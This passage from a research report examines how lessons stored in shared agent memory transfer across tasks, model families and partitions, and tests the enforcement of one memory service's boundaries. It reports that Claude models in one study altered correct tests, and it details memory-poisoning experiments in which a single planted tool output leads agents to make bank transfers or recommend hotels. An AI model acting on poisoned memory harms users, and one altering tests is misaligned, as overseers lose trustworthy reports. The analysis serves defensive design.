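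Adding lessons can also do harm by crowding out better ones. In *LifeMem*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents learn in ten environments one after another, including household simulations, online shopping and data analysis. They measured how later lessons changed performance on earlier work, using three existing memory methods with three models each. In eight of the nine combinations, average performance on earlier work fell, by up to 9% of its previous level. With their own method, which sorts experience into groups before drawing lessons from it, performance rose by 3% to 7%.

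### How abstract the lessons were

One explanation for these conflicting results is that abstract lessons transfer well between kinds of task and detailed ones don't. *Memory Transfer Learning* offers the most direct evidence, because it stored the same experience in four forms.

| What the agent read from other benchmarks | Average success, GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.3% |
| Full record of commands and results | 53.4% |
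| Reusable sequence of commands | 53.8% |
| Summary of what happened and why | 54.6% |
| General insight, with no file names or details | 56.0% |

The full records helped on average but lowered performance on two benchmarks. On one set of command-line tasks, success fell from 31.5% to 27.0%. Agents tended to copy commands that didn't suit the new task. For example, one agent applied an R file-writing routine to a C++ task.

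The researchers also compared lessons within the most abstract form. They asked a model to guess the original task from each lesson, then split the lessons by whether the task was easy or hard to guess. The hard-to-guess lessons did better, but by only 1.1 points. Abstraction seems to matter, though most of the evidence comes from comparing formats that also differ in length and layout.

The same explanation would fit *GDPevo*. Its conventions are specific by design, and an agent that sees correct answers can copy many details, while one that sees only scores can copy few. Under a third method, agents saw neither answers nor scores but still gained 2.6 to 6.4 points in their own environments. They could at least learn to query the database and navigate the records. Those habits could help in another company, unlike a rule about when one company's invoices expire. This explanation is only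 plausible, because nobody measured how abstract the skills were.

Qiu and colleagues built the idea into their system, which lets an agent retrieve detailed records only from the environment it is working in but read general skills drawn from several environments. In one test, agents that had learned from retail customer service had to handle airline customers. With GPT-4o mini, the general skills alone raised success from 32% to 38%, while two methods that retrieved past records lowered it to 26%. With DeepSeek, those two methods raised success from 38% to 40% and 42%, and the general skills did no better than the better of the two. A more capable model may be better at ignoring details that don't apply.

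This suggests drawing the boundary by the form of the lesson as well as the kind of task. A designer could keep records and company conventions inside a partition and share working habits across partitions.

### Whether the agent had to read them

How lessons reached the agent also separates the bad results from the good ones, about as well as abstraction does. In *GDPevo*, the agent loaded a skill from another domain whether or not it suited the task. Belikova and colleagues also attached skills to tasks in advance, to test the skills without also testing the search for them. In the two experiments where transfer helped, the system selected lessons that seemed relevant.

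Tang and colleagues went furthest with this. Each of their skills has a trigger that describes when to use it and a list of limits on where it applies. An agent can call a skill only if several past attempts support it and its estimated benefit is positive. When they removed the filter that checks whether a skill applies, success fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points across the five domains. When they replaced the whole system with one flat store of experiences, agents did worse than with no memory at all in three domains. They ran these comparisons on their main tests, though, not on the pairs of domains.

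A filter on each lesson can keep out some of the unsuitable lessons that a task boundary would block, while letting useful ones through. But more elaborate selection is not always better. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, the simplest search, by similarity of meaning, scored 63.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 59.8% when a model chose the best three of 20 candidates and 60.8% when a model rewrote the lessons to suit the task. The researchers suspect that an agent can't easily tell at the start of a long task which knowledge it will need.

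### How alike the decisions were

In *EvoMemBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest another explanation: a lesson transfers when the new task calls for the same sequence of decisions. They built up lessons in one environment, froze them, and tested them in another, using several memory methods with DeepSeek V3.2.

Some of the tests involved software tools in four settings: a file system, vehicle controls, stock trading and travel booking. Others involved six types of household task in a single text-based simulator, such as heating or cooling an object and then putting it somewhere. Lessons from one tool setting helped fairly reliably in another, while transfer between household tasks was unstable and often useless or harmful. This is the opposite of what the names suggest, since heating and cooling sound more closely related than vehicles and stocks.

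The researchers attribute this to a routine that tool tasks share, in which the agent checks the current state, uses one result to choose the next call, and verifies the outcome. Household tasks in the simulator have more varied requirements. This would also explain the PDF result, where two jobs used the same file type but called for different decisions, and the coding result, where inspecting, editing and testing help an agent on all six benchmarks even though the benchmarks are quite different.

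It works less well for *GDPevo*. With reflect skills, two of the three cross-domain gains were in finance, which gained 5.9 points from customer relations and 6.5 from purchasing. Neither source environment has much obvious in common with investment strategy. Perhaps general habits had more chance to help on the finance tasks.

Room for improvement could also explain the *EvoMemBench* result. Without memory, the model completed between 26% and 64% of tasks in the four tool settings and between 56% and 94% in the six household categories, so the tool settings left more room for almost any advice to help. None of these studies measured how similar two tasks were before checking whether lessons transferred, so similarity is still an after-the-fact explanation that designers can't yet use to predict which partitions to merge.

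The quality of the lessons may matter more than where they come from. Wang and colleagues also tested memory built and used within a single setting. In stock trading, one memory method, ACE, cut the success rate from 54% to 14%, while another, ReasoningBank, raised it to 86%. This gap is far larger than any difference between domains in the transfer experiments.

### One poisoned observation in a mixed store

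The bad lessons discussed so far were honest mistakes. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested poisoning, in which an agent reads an outsider's text during its work and then stores it. The experiment is relevant here because agents used one memory for tasks from four domains: office work such as email and calendars, travel, banking, and Slack messages.

The researchers arranged tasks into 31 sequences of 5 to 60 tasks, mixing the domains. During the first task, they inserted the attacker's text once into a tool's output. The attacker did nothing more, and the agent continued with ordinary tasks, carrying over only what it retrieved from memory, so any later effect had to come through the store. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, with five publicly available memory systems that store information in different ways.

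Each attack had an aim in one of the four domains, such as getting the agent to recommend a certain hotel or to make a small bank transfer. The researchers ran every sequence four times, once with an aim in each domain. Their main measure, task-level reach, is

reach = later tasks in which the agent carried out the attacker's aim ÷ all later tasks

The first task doesn't count because the agent saw the text directly. The table gives reach for tasks in the attacker's target domain, for tasks in the other three domains, and for all later tasks. The last column is calculated from the others, given that three quarters of later tasks were outside the target domain.

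| Memory system | Reach inside target domain | Reach outside it | Reach overall | Share of affected tasks that lay outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letta | 38.1% | 6.4% | 14.3% | 33% |
| Memora | 24.0% | 3.2% | 8.4% | 29% |
| A-MEM | 22.3% | 3.5% | 8.2% | 32% |
| Mem0 | 17.6% | 2.7% | 6.4% | 32% |
| Graphiti | 10.9% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0% |

In four of the five systems, an agent sometimes carried out the attacker's aim during unrelated work, such as making a bank transfer when its task was to handle email. The rate was low for any one task, but these agents did many tasks. With Letta, 27% of runs included at least one such case.

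Search did little to keep the poison out of unrelated tasks. A-MEM retrieved it for 82% of tasks in the target domain and 66% of tasks outside it, and Letta for 58% and 55%. The difference was larger once A-MEM had retrieved the poison: the agent acted on it in 27% of tasks inside the target domain and 5% outside. The damage was limited mostly because the model didn't follow an instruction that was irrelevant to its current task.

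That may not hold for contamination by honest mistakes. An instruction to transfer money is plainly out of place in a calendar task, but a rule such as "always run steps one at a time" could seem reasonable almost anywhere. An agent might therefore apply such a rule outside the domain it came from more often than these figures suggest.

### What a task boundary would have contained

Yang and colleagues did not test a partitioned store, so their results give only indirect evidence about the effect of a task boundary. The table groups tasks by what the attacker wanted, whereas a partition would group lessons by the task in which the agent wrote them. These are often different domains, because an attacker can use text in a travel page to request a bank transfer. The last column of the table therefore does not show that a boundary would have stopped about a third of the harm.

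Suppose each domain had its own partition. The poison would stay in the partition for the first task, and only later tasks in that domain could retrieve it. There are two cases:

- The attacker's aim belongs to the same domain as the first task. The boundary then protects only tasks outside the target domain, which accounts for 29% to 33% of the affected tasks in four systems and none in Graphiti.
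- The aim belongs to another domain. The boundary then cuts the poison off from the domain where it does most of its damage, and from two of the other three. Only the first task's own domain remains exposed. If tasks are spread evenly, that leaves about a tenth of the affected tasks, so the boundary contains about 90%. With Graphiti it contains all of them.

The researchers ran each sequence with all four aims, so the first case applies to one run in four and the second to the other three. Average containment comes to about 75%, which is just the share of work outside any one of four equal partitions.

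This estimate assumes that an agent is as likely to act on poison from its own domain as on poison from elsewhere. Poison from its own domain may well be more likely to affect it, given how much ShareMem's users gained from lessons about the website they were on. The estimate also averages over attackers who chose their entry points without regard to the boundary. An attacker who knew about the partitions would plant the text in the domain it was meant to affect, and the boundary would then contain at most a third of the harm.

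A partition could also make the poison more effective inside its own domain, because it holds fewer entries to compete with the poison in each search. In another set of runs, the researchers filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations before the tasks began. Overall reach fell in all five systems, from 8.2% to 4.7% with A-MEM and from 14.3% to zero with Letta. With A-MEM and Memora, the main reason was that more entries competed with the poison.

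The timing of the boundary also matters. An agent that acts on poison may store a record of what it did, and that record can repeat the poisoned instruction. In the basic runs within single domains, 18% to 40% of the later tasks that retrieved poison retrieved at least one copy from an entry written or altered after the first task. In a mixed store, such copies would appear in the records of whatever domain the agent was working in at the time. A company that divided its store after an attack would then have poison in several partitions and have to search them all.

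### Deciding which kind of task it is

All of this assumes that the service has the correct domain for each task. Unlike a tenant label, a task label is a judgement and can be wrong.

Some of the benchmarks' tasks could reasonably go in more than one partition. One *MemoryDojo* task asks the agent to post employees' hobbies from a colleague's inbox to the company website. The benchmark files it under Slack, although it is as much web publishing as messaging. Zhou and colleagues place an environment called "Finance expense control" under enterprise resource planning rather than finance, and they count a public-health audit as data analysis. Of the 382 workplace tasks that Belikova and colleagues collected, 64 need two or three skills.

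Qiu and colleagues use GPT-5 mini to group records by workflow. When a new record arrives, the system finds the four most similar records, and the model decides whether the new one fits any of their groups or needs a new group. The system splits a group if it has more than 50 records and they vary enough.

The results depend partly on the order in which tasks arrive. GPT-4o mini averaged 44.1% across the tests when similar tasks came one after another, and 39.6% when the same tasks came in random order. Holding back five records at a time and sorting them together recovered slightly less than half of the loss. Most companies' agents don't receive tasks grouped by type, so the lower figures are probably closer to how a real service would perform.

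Sorting errors also compound, because the service labels a task once when an agent writes a lesson and again when another agent looks for one. If each label is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, a lesson and an agent that needs it end up in the same partition only about 81% of the time. In the other 19% of cases, the agent misses the lesson, in addition to any lessons the boundary was meant to block. A tenth of the bad lessons also go into partitions where they don't belong.

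Poisoning makes this worse, because a model that labels a task by reading about it may also read text that an attacker wrote, and the attacker might then be able to influence where the lesson goes. The service could instead assign partitions using information it already has, such as an agent's tool permissions. An agent that can move money would then belong to the banking partition, regardless of its task description. But tool permissions would not have separated the project managers from the data scientists, because both were just opening PDFs.

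## Separating model families: lessons written by one model and read by another

Every call specifies a model, so a service can label lessons by model family without the sorting errors that affect task labels. Whether to separate lessons by family depends on how well one model's lessons work for another. In experiments from 2026, most lessons from other models worked. A model's own lessons were often better, and a few from other models did serious damage.

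### Two models that swapped stores

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 on requests from simulated bank customers. Each model could search about 700 policy documents, and an attempt succeeded if the model left the bank's database in exactly the right state. Each model attempted 97 tasks four times. After a failure, it received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for what to do when a customer behaves in a certain way. The researchers then froze the two finished stores of rules and let each model read the other's. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

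| Model | No memory | Own store, all four rounds | Own store, fourth round | Other model's finished store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 17.0% | 23.7% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 39.7% | 49.5% | 31.4% |

Both models gained from borrowed lessons, but both did better with Sonnet's store than with Mistral's. The fourth-round column gives the fairer comparison, because each model's own store started empty while the borrowed one was full from the first attempt. In that column, Mistral's advantage from borrowing is 5 points rather than 12, and Sonnet's disadvantage is 18 points rather than 8.

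The stores differed mainly in how many tasks they covered that the other model had not solved without memory. Sonnet solved 49 such tasks while building its store, and Mistral solved only 7. On these tasks, Mistral succeeded in 31% of attempts with Sonnet's lessons, and Sonnet succeeded in 32% with Mistral's. The 32% comes from 9 successes in 28 attempts, and four of those successes were on a single task, so it shows little more than that a weaker model's lessons can help a stronger one.

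The test also made transfer fairly easy, because each store held rules built from verified answers to the same tasks that the borrowing model then faced. Lessons that an agent works out without verified answers might transfer less well.

### Borrowed lessons against a model's own

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvoSkills*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write skills for 85 professional tasks and gave the skills to six other models. All six improved, by 35 to 44 percentage points. Mistral Large 3 went from 4.9% to 43.1%. GPT-5.2 was the only one of the six that also wrote its own skills, and it scored 69.8% with those and 65.0% with Opus's. The two other Claude models gained 43 and 44 points, slightly more than the rest, which may reflect a small advantage to sharing skills within a model family.

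These gains are so large partly because Opus had developed each skill on the same task, using up to five rounds of results from the hidden tests, so the model reading the skill got something close to a worked solution. *Memory Transfer Learning* gave agents lessons from other benchmarks, which is closer to what a general store provides, and the gains were much smaller. GPT-5 mini succeeded on 51.5% of first attempts without lessons, 51.8% with DeepSeek's, 52.8% with Qwen's and 54.3% with its own. DeepSeek gained 1.5 points from GPT-5 mini's lessons and 2.5 from its own. Qwen gained 1.1 points from GPT-5 mini's lessons and the same from its own.

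*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest comparison. Models from the Qwen, Gemma and Gemini families developed skills on five benchmarks, and other models then received some of those skills, in 56 combinations of borrowed skill, reader and benchmark. The reader did better with the borrowed skill than with none in 49 of them. In 54 combinations the reader also had its own skill, and the borrowed one was better in 23 and equal in three.

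A model was about as likely to do better with another model's skill as with its own, but the individual differences could be large. On mathematics problems, Gemma scored 56.7% with its own skill and 73.7% with one from Qwen. On questions about long documents, Gemini gained 12 points from its own skill and nothing from either Qwen skill it tried. Tang and colleagues conclude that finding a useful procedure and carrying it out are separate abilities, so the model that writes the best lessons may not be the one that uses them best.

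If each model detects different things, lessons drawn from several models' work might be better than lessons drawn from one model's. Belikova and colleagues found that skills built from several models' records scored 73.1%, while skills built from a single model's records scored between 36.0% and 59.4%, depending on the model. Weaker models supplied better material than stronger ones, perhaps because their failed attempts show what can go wrong. A procedure that several models needed is also less likely to reflect one model's habits. A strict family boundary that separated work records as well as finished lessons would prevent skills from being built this way.

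However, Tablan and colleagues cite MemCollab, a 2026 system whose developers found that passing one model's memory to another unchanged can make the second model perform worse than it would with no memory. The memory contains the first model's own shortcuts as well as knowledge of the task.

### A fact about spreadsheets and a workaround for a small model

The worst case in the *WikiSkill* experiment shows how this happens. Qwen-3.5-4B, the smallest model tested, developed one skill for editing spreadsheets and another for answering questions about long documents. The table gives each reader's score without a skill and with the small model's skill.

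| Reader | Spreadsheets | Long documents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B, the author | 14.6% → 21.1% | 30.2% → 28.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 24.3% → 25.0% | 35.9% → 40.3% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 40.8% → 40.6% | 42.1% → 52.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48.3% → 37.1% | 43.3% → 42.1% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 50.5% → 18.1% | 48.6% → 48.5% |

The spreadsheet skill contained instructions to write Python as single-line commands and rules for converting text. These helped the small model avoid errors when it ran its code, but stopped Gemini from writing one script for the whole job. The skill also split checking into many small steps, so Gemini sometimes reached its action limit before finishing.

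Suppose the small model had written two lessons after a day of spreadsheet work:

- "The Python library used here saves formulas without calculating them. If a later step needs the result, write the calculated value into the cell."
- "Write Python as single-line commands. Longer scripts fail."

The first lesson is a fact about the library, so it holds for any model, as does the billing agent's lesson about test order. Gemini should benefit from it as much as Qwen does, until someone changes the library.

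The second lesson reads like another fact about the environment, but it describes a small model's failure to write longer scripts. Gemini can write them. If it follows the lesson, it splits a twenty-line script into many commands, each of which uses one of its limited actions and may have to reload the file. It then runs out of actions halfway through a job it could have done in one step. The lesson omits which model's scripts failed, so Gemini has no warning that the lesson may not apply to it.

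A useful check is whether the lesson would still be true if another model had done the work. A writer could also record the observation behind the rule: "Qwen-3.5-4B's scripts of more than ten lines failed with indentation errors." This would indicate that the advice might not apply to Gemini. Some lessons will remain hard to place because a failure can also come from the software around the model, such as a command tool that cuts off long output. Two families using that tool would both need the lesson, but the same model might not need it with a different tool.

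The table also gives reason for caution about partitioning by family. On spreadsheets, readers that did better without the skill generally lost more with it. Qwen-3.6-27B gained nothing from the skill, even though a model in its own family wrote it. Yet the spreadsheet skill that Qwen-3.6-27B wrote raised Gemma to 72.0%, above the 68.0% Gemma reached with its own. The document skill's results look more like a family effect, since the skill hurt the model that wrote it and helped only the two larger Qwen models. Tang and colleagues explain that result by size as well, because the small model got lost in long documents and stopped following the skill's instructions.

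### Keeping a separate record for each reader

A store can let every family read a lesson and still keep track of whom it helps. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *XferAgent*, describe a shared store that merges similar lessons from different agents but records results separately for each agent that used them. In simplified form, the system estimates a lesson's value to a particular reader as

value = (reader's own successes + κ × other agents' success rate) ÷ (reader's own uses + κ)

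The constant κ sets how many uses to count the other agents' experience as. Suppose κ is 4, and other agents succeed at 80% of tasks when given the single-line rule. A new Gemini agent starts with an estimated success rate of 0.8. After it uses the rule six times and succeeds once, the estimate falls to (1 + 4 × 0.8) ÷ (6 + 4), or 0.42. The rule then ranks lower for that agent but stays near the top for the agents it helps.

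An operator could keep one such record for each family instead of each agent. The operator doesn't have to decide in advance which lessons are workarounds, but the reader has to fail a few times before it learns. The method also gives every lesson in the prompt equal credit for the result, so a bad lesson that usually appears beside good ones can keep a high score for a long time.

### Whether shared lessons make two families fail together

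Some operators run two model families on purpose. One family may review the other's work, or both may do the same task so that the operator acts only when they agree. For these operators, there is an argument against a common store even if every family does better with it:

1. Two families make some of their mistakes on different tasks.
2. The operator relies on this, because a mistake gets through only when both families make it.
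3. Agents act on the lessons they read, including false ones.
4. If both families read the same store, a false lesson can mislead both on the same task.
5. So both will make some mistakes that one of them would otherwise have caught, and the operator loses part of the protection that the second family was meant to provide.

Suppose each family fails on 10% of tasks independently of the other, and a false lesson misleads its reader on 2%. With separate stores and different false lessons, each family fails on 11.8% of tasks, and both fail on 1.4%. With a common store, each family still fails on 11.8%, but both fail on 3.0%, so the pair lets through more than twice as many mistakes.

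Good shared lessons may not make up for this. If they cut each family's own failures from 10% to 7%, both families still fail on the same 2.5% of tasks. The operator would see that each model had improved and might not notice that the pair had become less safe. Sharing would also help an attacker, because a single poisoned lesson would reach both families. In the *MemoryDojo* tests, poison tuned on one model also worked on others.

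The first premise is the easiest to doubt. If two families already fail on mostly the same tasks, sharing a store removes less protection against joint failure. Suppose that each family fails 10 of every 100 tasks, and 6 of those are tasks that neither family can solve. Sharing then raises joint failures from 6.2% to 7.9%, a much smaller proportional increase.

In the banking experiment, when neither model had memory, Sonnet solved every task that Mistral solved. Adding Mistral as a second model would therefore not have solved any task that Sonnet always failed. A second family protects the operator only if it does well on some tasks that the first handles badly.

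Families may also respond differently to the same bad lesson. The small model's spreadsheet skill lowered Gemini's score by 32 points and Gemma's by 11, while the larger Qwen models' scores hardly changed. If a reviewer ignored a bad rule, the operator would keep some protection even with a shared store. But operators can't count on this in advance, and a plausible false fact, such as a wrong refund limit, would probably mislead families more evenly than a rule about coding style.

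Models with separate stores can still make the same mistakes, because models that do similar work may draw the same wrong conclusion. In the software-test experiment by Liang and colleagues, three Claude models that each kept their own notes all went on to alter correct tests. Those models came from one family, so the result doesn't show how often different families would arrive at the same false lesson.

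None of these transfer experiments was designed to test the argument, but the task-by-task results that Tablan and colleagues publish allow a rough check. When each model used its own store, Sonnet and Mistral both failed all four attempts on 29 of the 97 tasks. When both used Sonnet's store, that fell to 26. Mistral solved 51 tasks with Sonnet's store instead of 32 with its own, but most of its new successes were on tasks that Sonnet could already do, so the pair together solved only three more.

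The common store therefore did no harm here, though it added little to what the pair could do. The two models failed the same tasks somewhat more often than chance would predict. Given how many tasks each model failed, independent failures would have overlapped on about 23 tasks with separate stores and 17 with the common one. Some of that change is expected, because a model that improves is left with the hardest tasks.

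This check provides little evidence about false lessons, because the rules came from verified answers. A proper test would plant the same false lessons in a store that two families share, plant different ones in two separate stores, and count how often both families give the same wrong answer. Until someone runs it, the argument for separating families is strongest for operators who use one family to review another. They can give the reviewer its own store, or none, and let the models that do the work share everything.

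### When the model is replaced

A model family's store usually outlasts the model version that wrote it. When the developer releases a new version, the operator can keep the old lessons, delete them or test them again. If the operator switches to another family, a strict boundary between families means that the new family starts with an empty partition and no model reads the old family's lessons.

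Deleting the store when the model changes would lose the gains from its lessons. In the banking experiment, Sonnet solved 26 of 97 tasks in its first round, when its store was empty, and 48 in its fourth. The new model would also start with an empty store, although a better model would probably solve more than 26 tasks in its first round.

Keeping everything has a less obvious drawback. In these experiments, the closest example of an upgrade within a family is the move from Qwen-3.5-4B to the newer and larger Qwen-3.6-27B. The table shows the larger model's scores with no skill, with the smaller model's skill, and with a skill it developed itself.

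| Benchmark | No skill | Inherited skill | New skill of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33.9% | 62.6% | 61.9% |
| Web search | 27.5% | 41.6% | 41.6% |
| Long documents | 42.1% | 52.9% | 53.7% |
| Household tasks | 52.8% | 72.1% | 77.6% |
| Spreadsheets | 40.8% | 40.6% | 81.7% |

On the first three benchmarks, the larger model had almost nothing to gain by relearning. On spreadsheets, the inherited skill was useless, and a new one added 41 points. An operator who compared scores with and without the old spreadsheet skill would see no harm in keeping it. The operator would detect the loss only by also letting the new model learn without the old skill. Du's self-reinforcing error makes the loss harder to detect, since a model that keeps reading "write single-line commands" may never try a longer script.

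*SkillAdam* (2026) tested a move in the other direction, from GPT-5.5 to the smaller, older GPT-5.4-mini. An operator might make this move to save money. The paper copied over unchanged skills from two methods, its own and the earlier SkillOpt. Across six benchmarks, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.9% without skills, 67.8% with *SkillAdam*'s skills and 63.1% with SkillOpt's. But on household tasks, the SkillOpt skill lowered the smaller model's score from 73.1% to 66.4%, even though a SkillOpt skill had helped GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark. Skills that are safe for one model can therefore hurt another in the same family, whether the new model is stronger or weaker.

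A family label is too coarse because it doesn't distinguish between the two Qwen models in the table. Labelling each lesson with the exact model and version that wrote it would let an operator find the lessons to recheck after replacing a model. Facts about a bank's rules or a software library can stay if they are still true. The operator should retest advice about how to write code, how much to check or how to divide up a task, and should include a comparison with a period in which the new model works without that advice.

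Belikova and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a design that would make this easier. A skill would have a common body that every model reads, plus a short preface for each model with the adjustments it needs. An operator who replaced the model would only need to discard that model's preface. The lessons would be hard to sort correctly when they are written, and a workaround that its author mistakes for a fact would end up in the common body, where every later model would read it.

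## A live memory service whose partitions were tested

A boundary contains contamination only if the software enforces it, and the containment estimates so far assume that it does. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (June 2026) tested this enforcement on MemClaw, a commercial service that stores memories for many companies' agents. These memories include facts and decisions as well as lessons.

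Three of the paper's five authors work for the company that makes MemClaw, since renamed Caura, so the company was testing its own product. The paper does report faults that the company could have withheld, and the researchers published their test program, ArgusFleet, and a log of every run.

### Agent, fleet and tenant

In MemClaw, each agent belongs to a fleet, which is a group of agents that work together, and each fleet belongs to a tenant. Each memory is open to the agent that wrote it, to that agent's fleet, or to the whole tenant, with fleet scope as the default. If a company put its coding agents in one fleet and its invoice agents in another, the fleet boundary would work as a task boundary.

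Each agent also has a trust level. At level 0 it can only read, at level 1 it can write in its own fleet, at level 2 it can read other fleets, and at level 3 it can write to them. The researchers state the rule that all this should enforce as a condition on every retrieval:

agent a receives memory m ⟹ a is entitled to the scope of m

The rule applies to every way an agent can get a memory. Enforcing it in search gives little protection if it isn't also enforced everywhere else.

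### What crossed the boundaries

The researchers set up four fleets of six agents within one tenant. One agent in each fleet wrote two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself alone. Each of the 24 agents then tried to find all eight secrets, making 192 attempts in total. The rule allowed 28 of these and forbade the other 164.

When the agents used search and asked only for their own fleet's memories, they still received the secret in 72 of the 164 forbidden attempts (44%). Only 20 of the 164 attempts were between members of the same fleet, so at least 52 of the leaks crossed from one fleet to another. Search also missed 4 of the 28 secrets it should have found.

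In another test, one agent wrote 40 facts for its fleet, and two agents from outside the fleet searched for each of them. None of these 80 searches found anything, while agents inside the fleet succeeded in 117 of 120 cases. The paper's abstract reports no observed leakage between fleets, which is true only of this test. MemClaw's own summary, *AI memory is a distributed-systems problem* (2026), describes search as enforcing the full scope and leaves out the 72 leaks.

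The paper doesn't explain why the tests disagree. The leaking searches used a key that gives access to the whole tenant, so they exposed nothing that the key's holder was barred from seeing. But searches for one fleet's memories returned another's.

This is the study's most important finding for contamination, because agents find most lessons by searching. In the *MemoryDojo* poisoning test, four task partitions would have contained about 75% of the harm. If 44% of what should stay out got through, they would have contained only about 42%. This figure is pessimistic because the study's searches repeated the secret's own wording, and an ordinary query would probably match a lesson from another partition less often.

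An agent can also fetch a memory directly if it knows the identifier. To test this, the researchers created separate keys for two agents in the same fleet, one at trust level 1 and one at level 2. The level 1 agent should not have been able to read another fleet's memory, but it could. The service correctly identified the agent, but the code handling the request checked only the tenant.

The company fixed this the next day. In a larger retest, level 1 agents failed in all 36 attempts to read other fleets' memories, and level 2 agents succeeded in all 36 of theirs. A refused agent now gets the same answer as if the memory didn't exist, so it can't tell whether the memory exists.

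Saltzer and Schroeder's rule about checking every access was meant to prevent this failure. The failure probably posed a greater risk of disclosure than of contamination, because an agent seldom fetches a lesson by identifier unless something points it to that lesson. Identifiers can spread, though, because when MemClaw merges several memories into one, the merged version lists the identifiers of its sources.

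Customers probably care most about the boundary between tenants, which the study did not test. The paper says that tenant isolation held on every path, but all the measurements came from a single tenant, so no agent tried to reach another tenant's memories. The claim is based on the code, which compares the tenant identifier in each request with the memory's own. The researchers expect cross-tenant requests to fail and leave the test for future work. That expectation is reasonable, but they had also expected agent keys to close the gap between fleets, and the keys failed to do so when tested.

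### A correction that looked like a duplicate

The study found another fault in how MemClaw handles corrections. When an agent writes a memory, a filter rejects it if its text is too similar to that of an existing memory. If the filter accepts it, a background check looks for older memories that the new one contradicts and marks them as outdated.

A correction often looks like a duplicate of the statement it corrects. Suppose the billing company's store holds "Run the test suite in file order, not in parallel." A developer removes the shared table, and an agent writes "Run the test suite in parallel, not in file order." The two sentences use the same words but have opposite meanings. If the filter rejects the new one, it never reaches the contradiction check, and every agent that searches for advice on tests still gets the old rule.

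To measure this, the researchers wrote 200 pairs of contradictory facts. The filter refused 206 of the 400 writes, and both facts got through in only 90 pairs. In all 90, the service's contradiction check marked the older fact as out of date within about six seconds.

The refusal rate of about half is probably higher than it would be for real corrections. Many refused writes were exact copies, partly because the test program had a limited range of phrases. The filter also refused first statements about as often as second ones. The researchers could not separate the effect of repeated phrases from the fault itself.

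The perfect score also covers only facts with a single possible value, such as the region where a service runs. For other text, the service finds similar memories and asks a language model whether they conflict, according to MemClaw's *Memory hygiene at scale*. Most lessons would be checked this way, which the study did not measure. In the tutorial's example, an agent raises a recorded limit from 100 requests a minute to 300, and the service correctly flags the old figure. That correction is longer than the original and explains why the limit changed, which may have helped it pass the filter.

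The researchers suggest running the contradiction check first when a write has a structured subject and value, or making the filter more lenient for such writes. Operators can also bypass the filter, because an agent can retract a memory by changing its status directly. But this requires knowing which memory is wrong, and a partitioned store may hold many copies of it. Suppose 20 partitions have each learned the same false lesson, and each has a 90% chance of accepting a correction. The chance that all 20 accept it is only 12%, and on average two partitions keep the false version. An operator who sends out a correction should check that the old lesson is gone from every partition.

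A bad lesson can spread quickly. When the researchers stored eight facts and searched for each one immediately, each fact turned up in its first search, usually in under a second.

### Tracing a memory to its source

Before withdrawing a lesson, an operator usually wants to know where it came from. The researchers wrote 50 chains of four memories, each about an incident such as a spike in checkout errors. The four memories were an observation, a hypothesis, a fix and a verification, and each one after the first referred to the one before it. ArgusFleet traced all 50 chains from the last memory back to the first and found the correct writer at every step. A typical lookup took about 0.3 seconds.

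Earlier runs had lost some chains because MemClaw accepted at most ten writes a second from a tenant, and the test abandoned the rest of a chain when a write was rejected. The researchers got complete chains by slowing down to eight writes a second. A busy company's agents might exceed the limit.

The test program also supplied the links itself. The result shows that MemClaw preserves a record of sources, but an agent that doesn't report its sources will leave no chain to follow. Withdrawing a bad lesson requires following links in the other direction, from the lesson to everything agents later derived from it, which the study did not try.

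### How other companies draw the boundaries

The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends keeping partitions separate by default and allowing access across them only when a developer explicitly grants it. It permits shared partitions that are designed and authorised as such, like a product knowledge base that all support agents read.

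In Amazon's memory service, the path to a memory includes the user's identifier, and a separate permission policy limits which paths each agent can reach. If an agent builds the wrong path, the policy still blocks the request. A second layer like this might have stopped MemClaw's fetching fault, where one piece of code lacked a check. Amazon also recommends alarms for attempts to read across partitions. It recommends signatures too, which show whether someone has altered a memory since an agent wrote it but can't detect a lesson that was false from the start.

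Anthropic is more permissive, making its memory stores for developers writable by default. Its documentation warns that a malicious instruction in a web page could lead an agent to store something that agents trust in later sessions.

Products for office workers mostly separate memories by person. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Mem0 as tying each user's memory to an identifier that no other user can access. According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*, ChatGPT Business users can't share memories even with colleagues in the same workspace. This keeps one person's mistaken lessons from reaching everyone else, but it also keeps a newcomer from benefiting from what colleagues' assistants have learned.

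ChatGPT's shared projects partition memory by group. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* explains that chats in a shared project can draw on each other but not on any member's own memories, and that chats outside the project can't draw on those inside it. This keeps personal preferences out of the shared memory unless a member states one in the project. The hospital analyst's meaning of "last year" would still reach her colleague if they both asked their questions in the same project.

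Claude's projects are less separate by default. Each has its own memory, and Claude can't read one project's memory while working in another. But Claude can use a project's memory in ordinary chats, and memory from ordinary chats in any project. A lesson could therefore pass from one project to another through ordinary chats, unless the user turns off the setting that connects a project to the rest of the account.

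Claude Tag, which works in a team's chat channels, keeps one memory store for all public channels and a separate store for each private channel, according to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*. A private channel can read the shared store but not write to it. Lessons from a private channel therefore stay there, but a false lesson from any public channel can reach every private one. If a team later makes a private channel public, the channel's old memories don't move to the shared store.

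Projects and channels often correspond to kinds of work, so they can serve as rough task boundaries. None of these products separates memories by model family, and Caura's makers even advertise that agents from one developer can recall what another developer's agents wrote.

Even when memories are private, documents that people pass to one another can carry contamination between their agents, as *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found.

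### What all the partitions still share

Partitions of a lesson store usually have at least four things in common:

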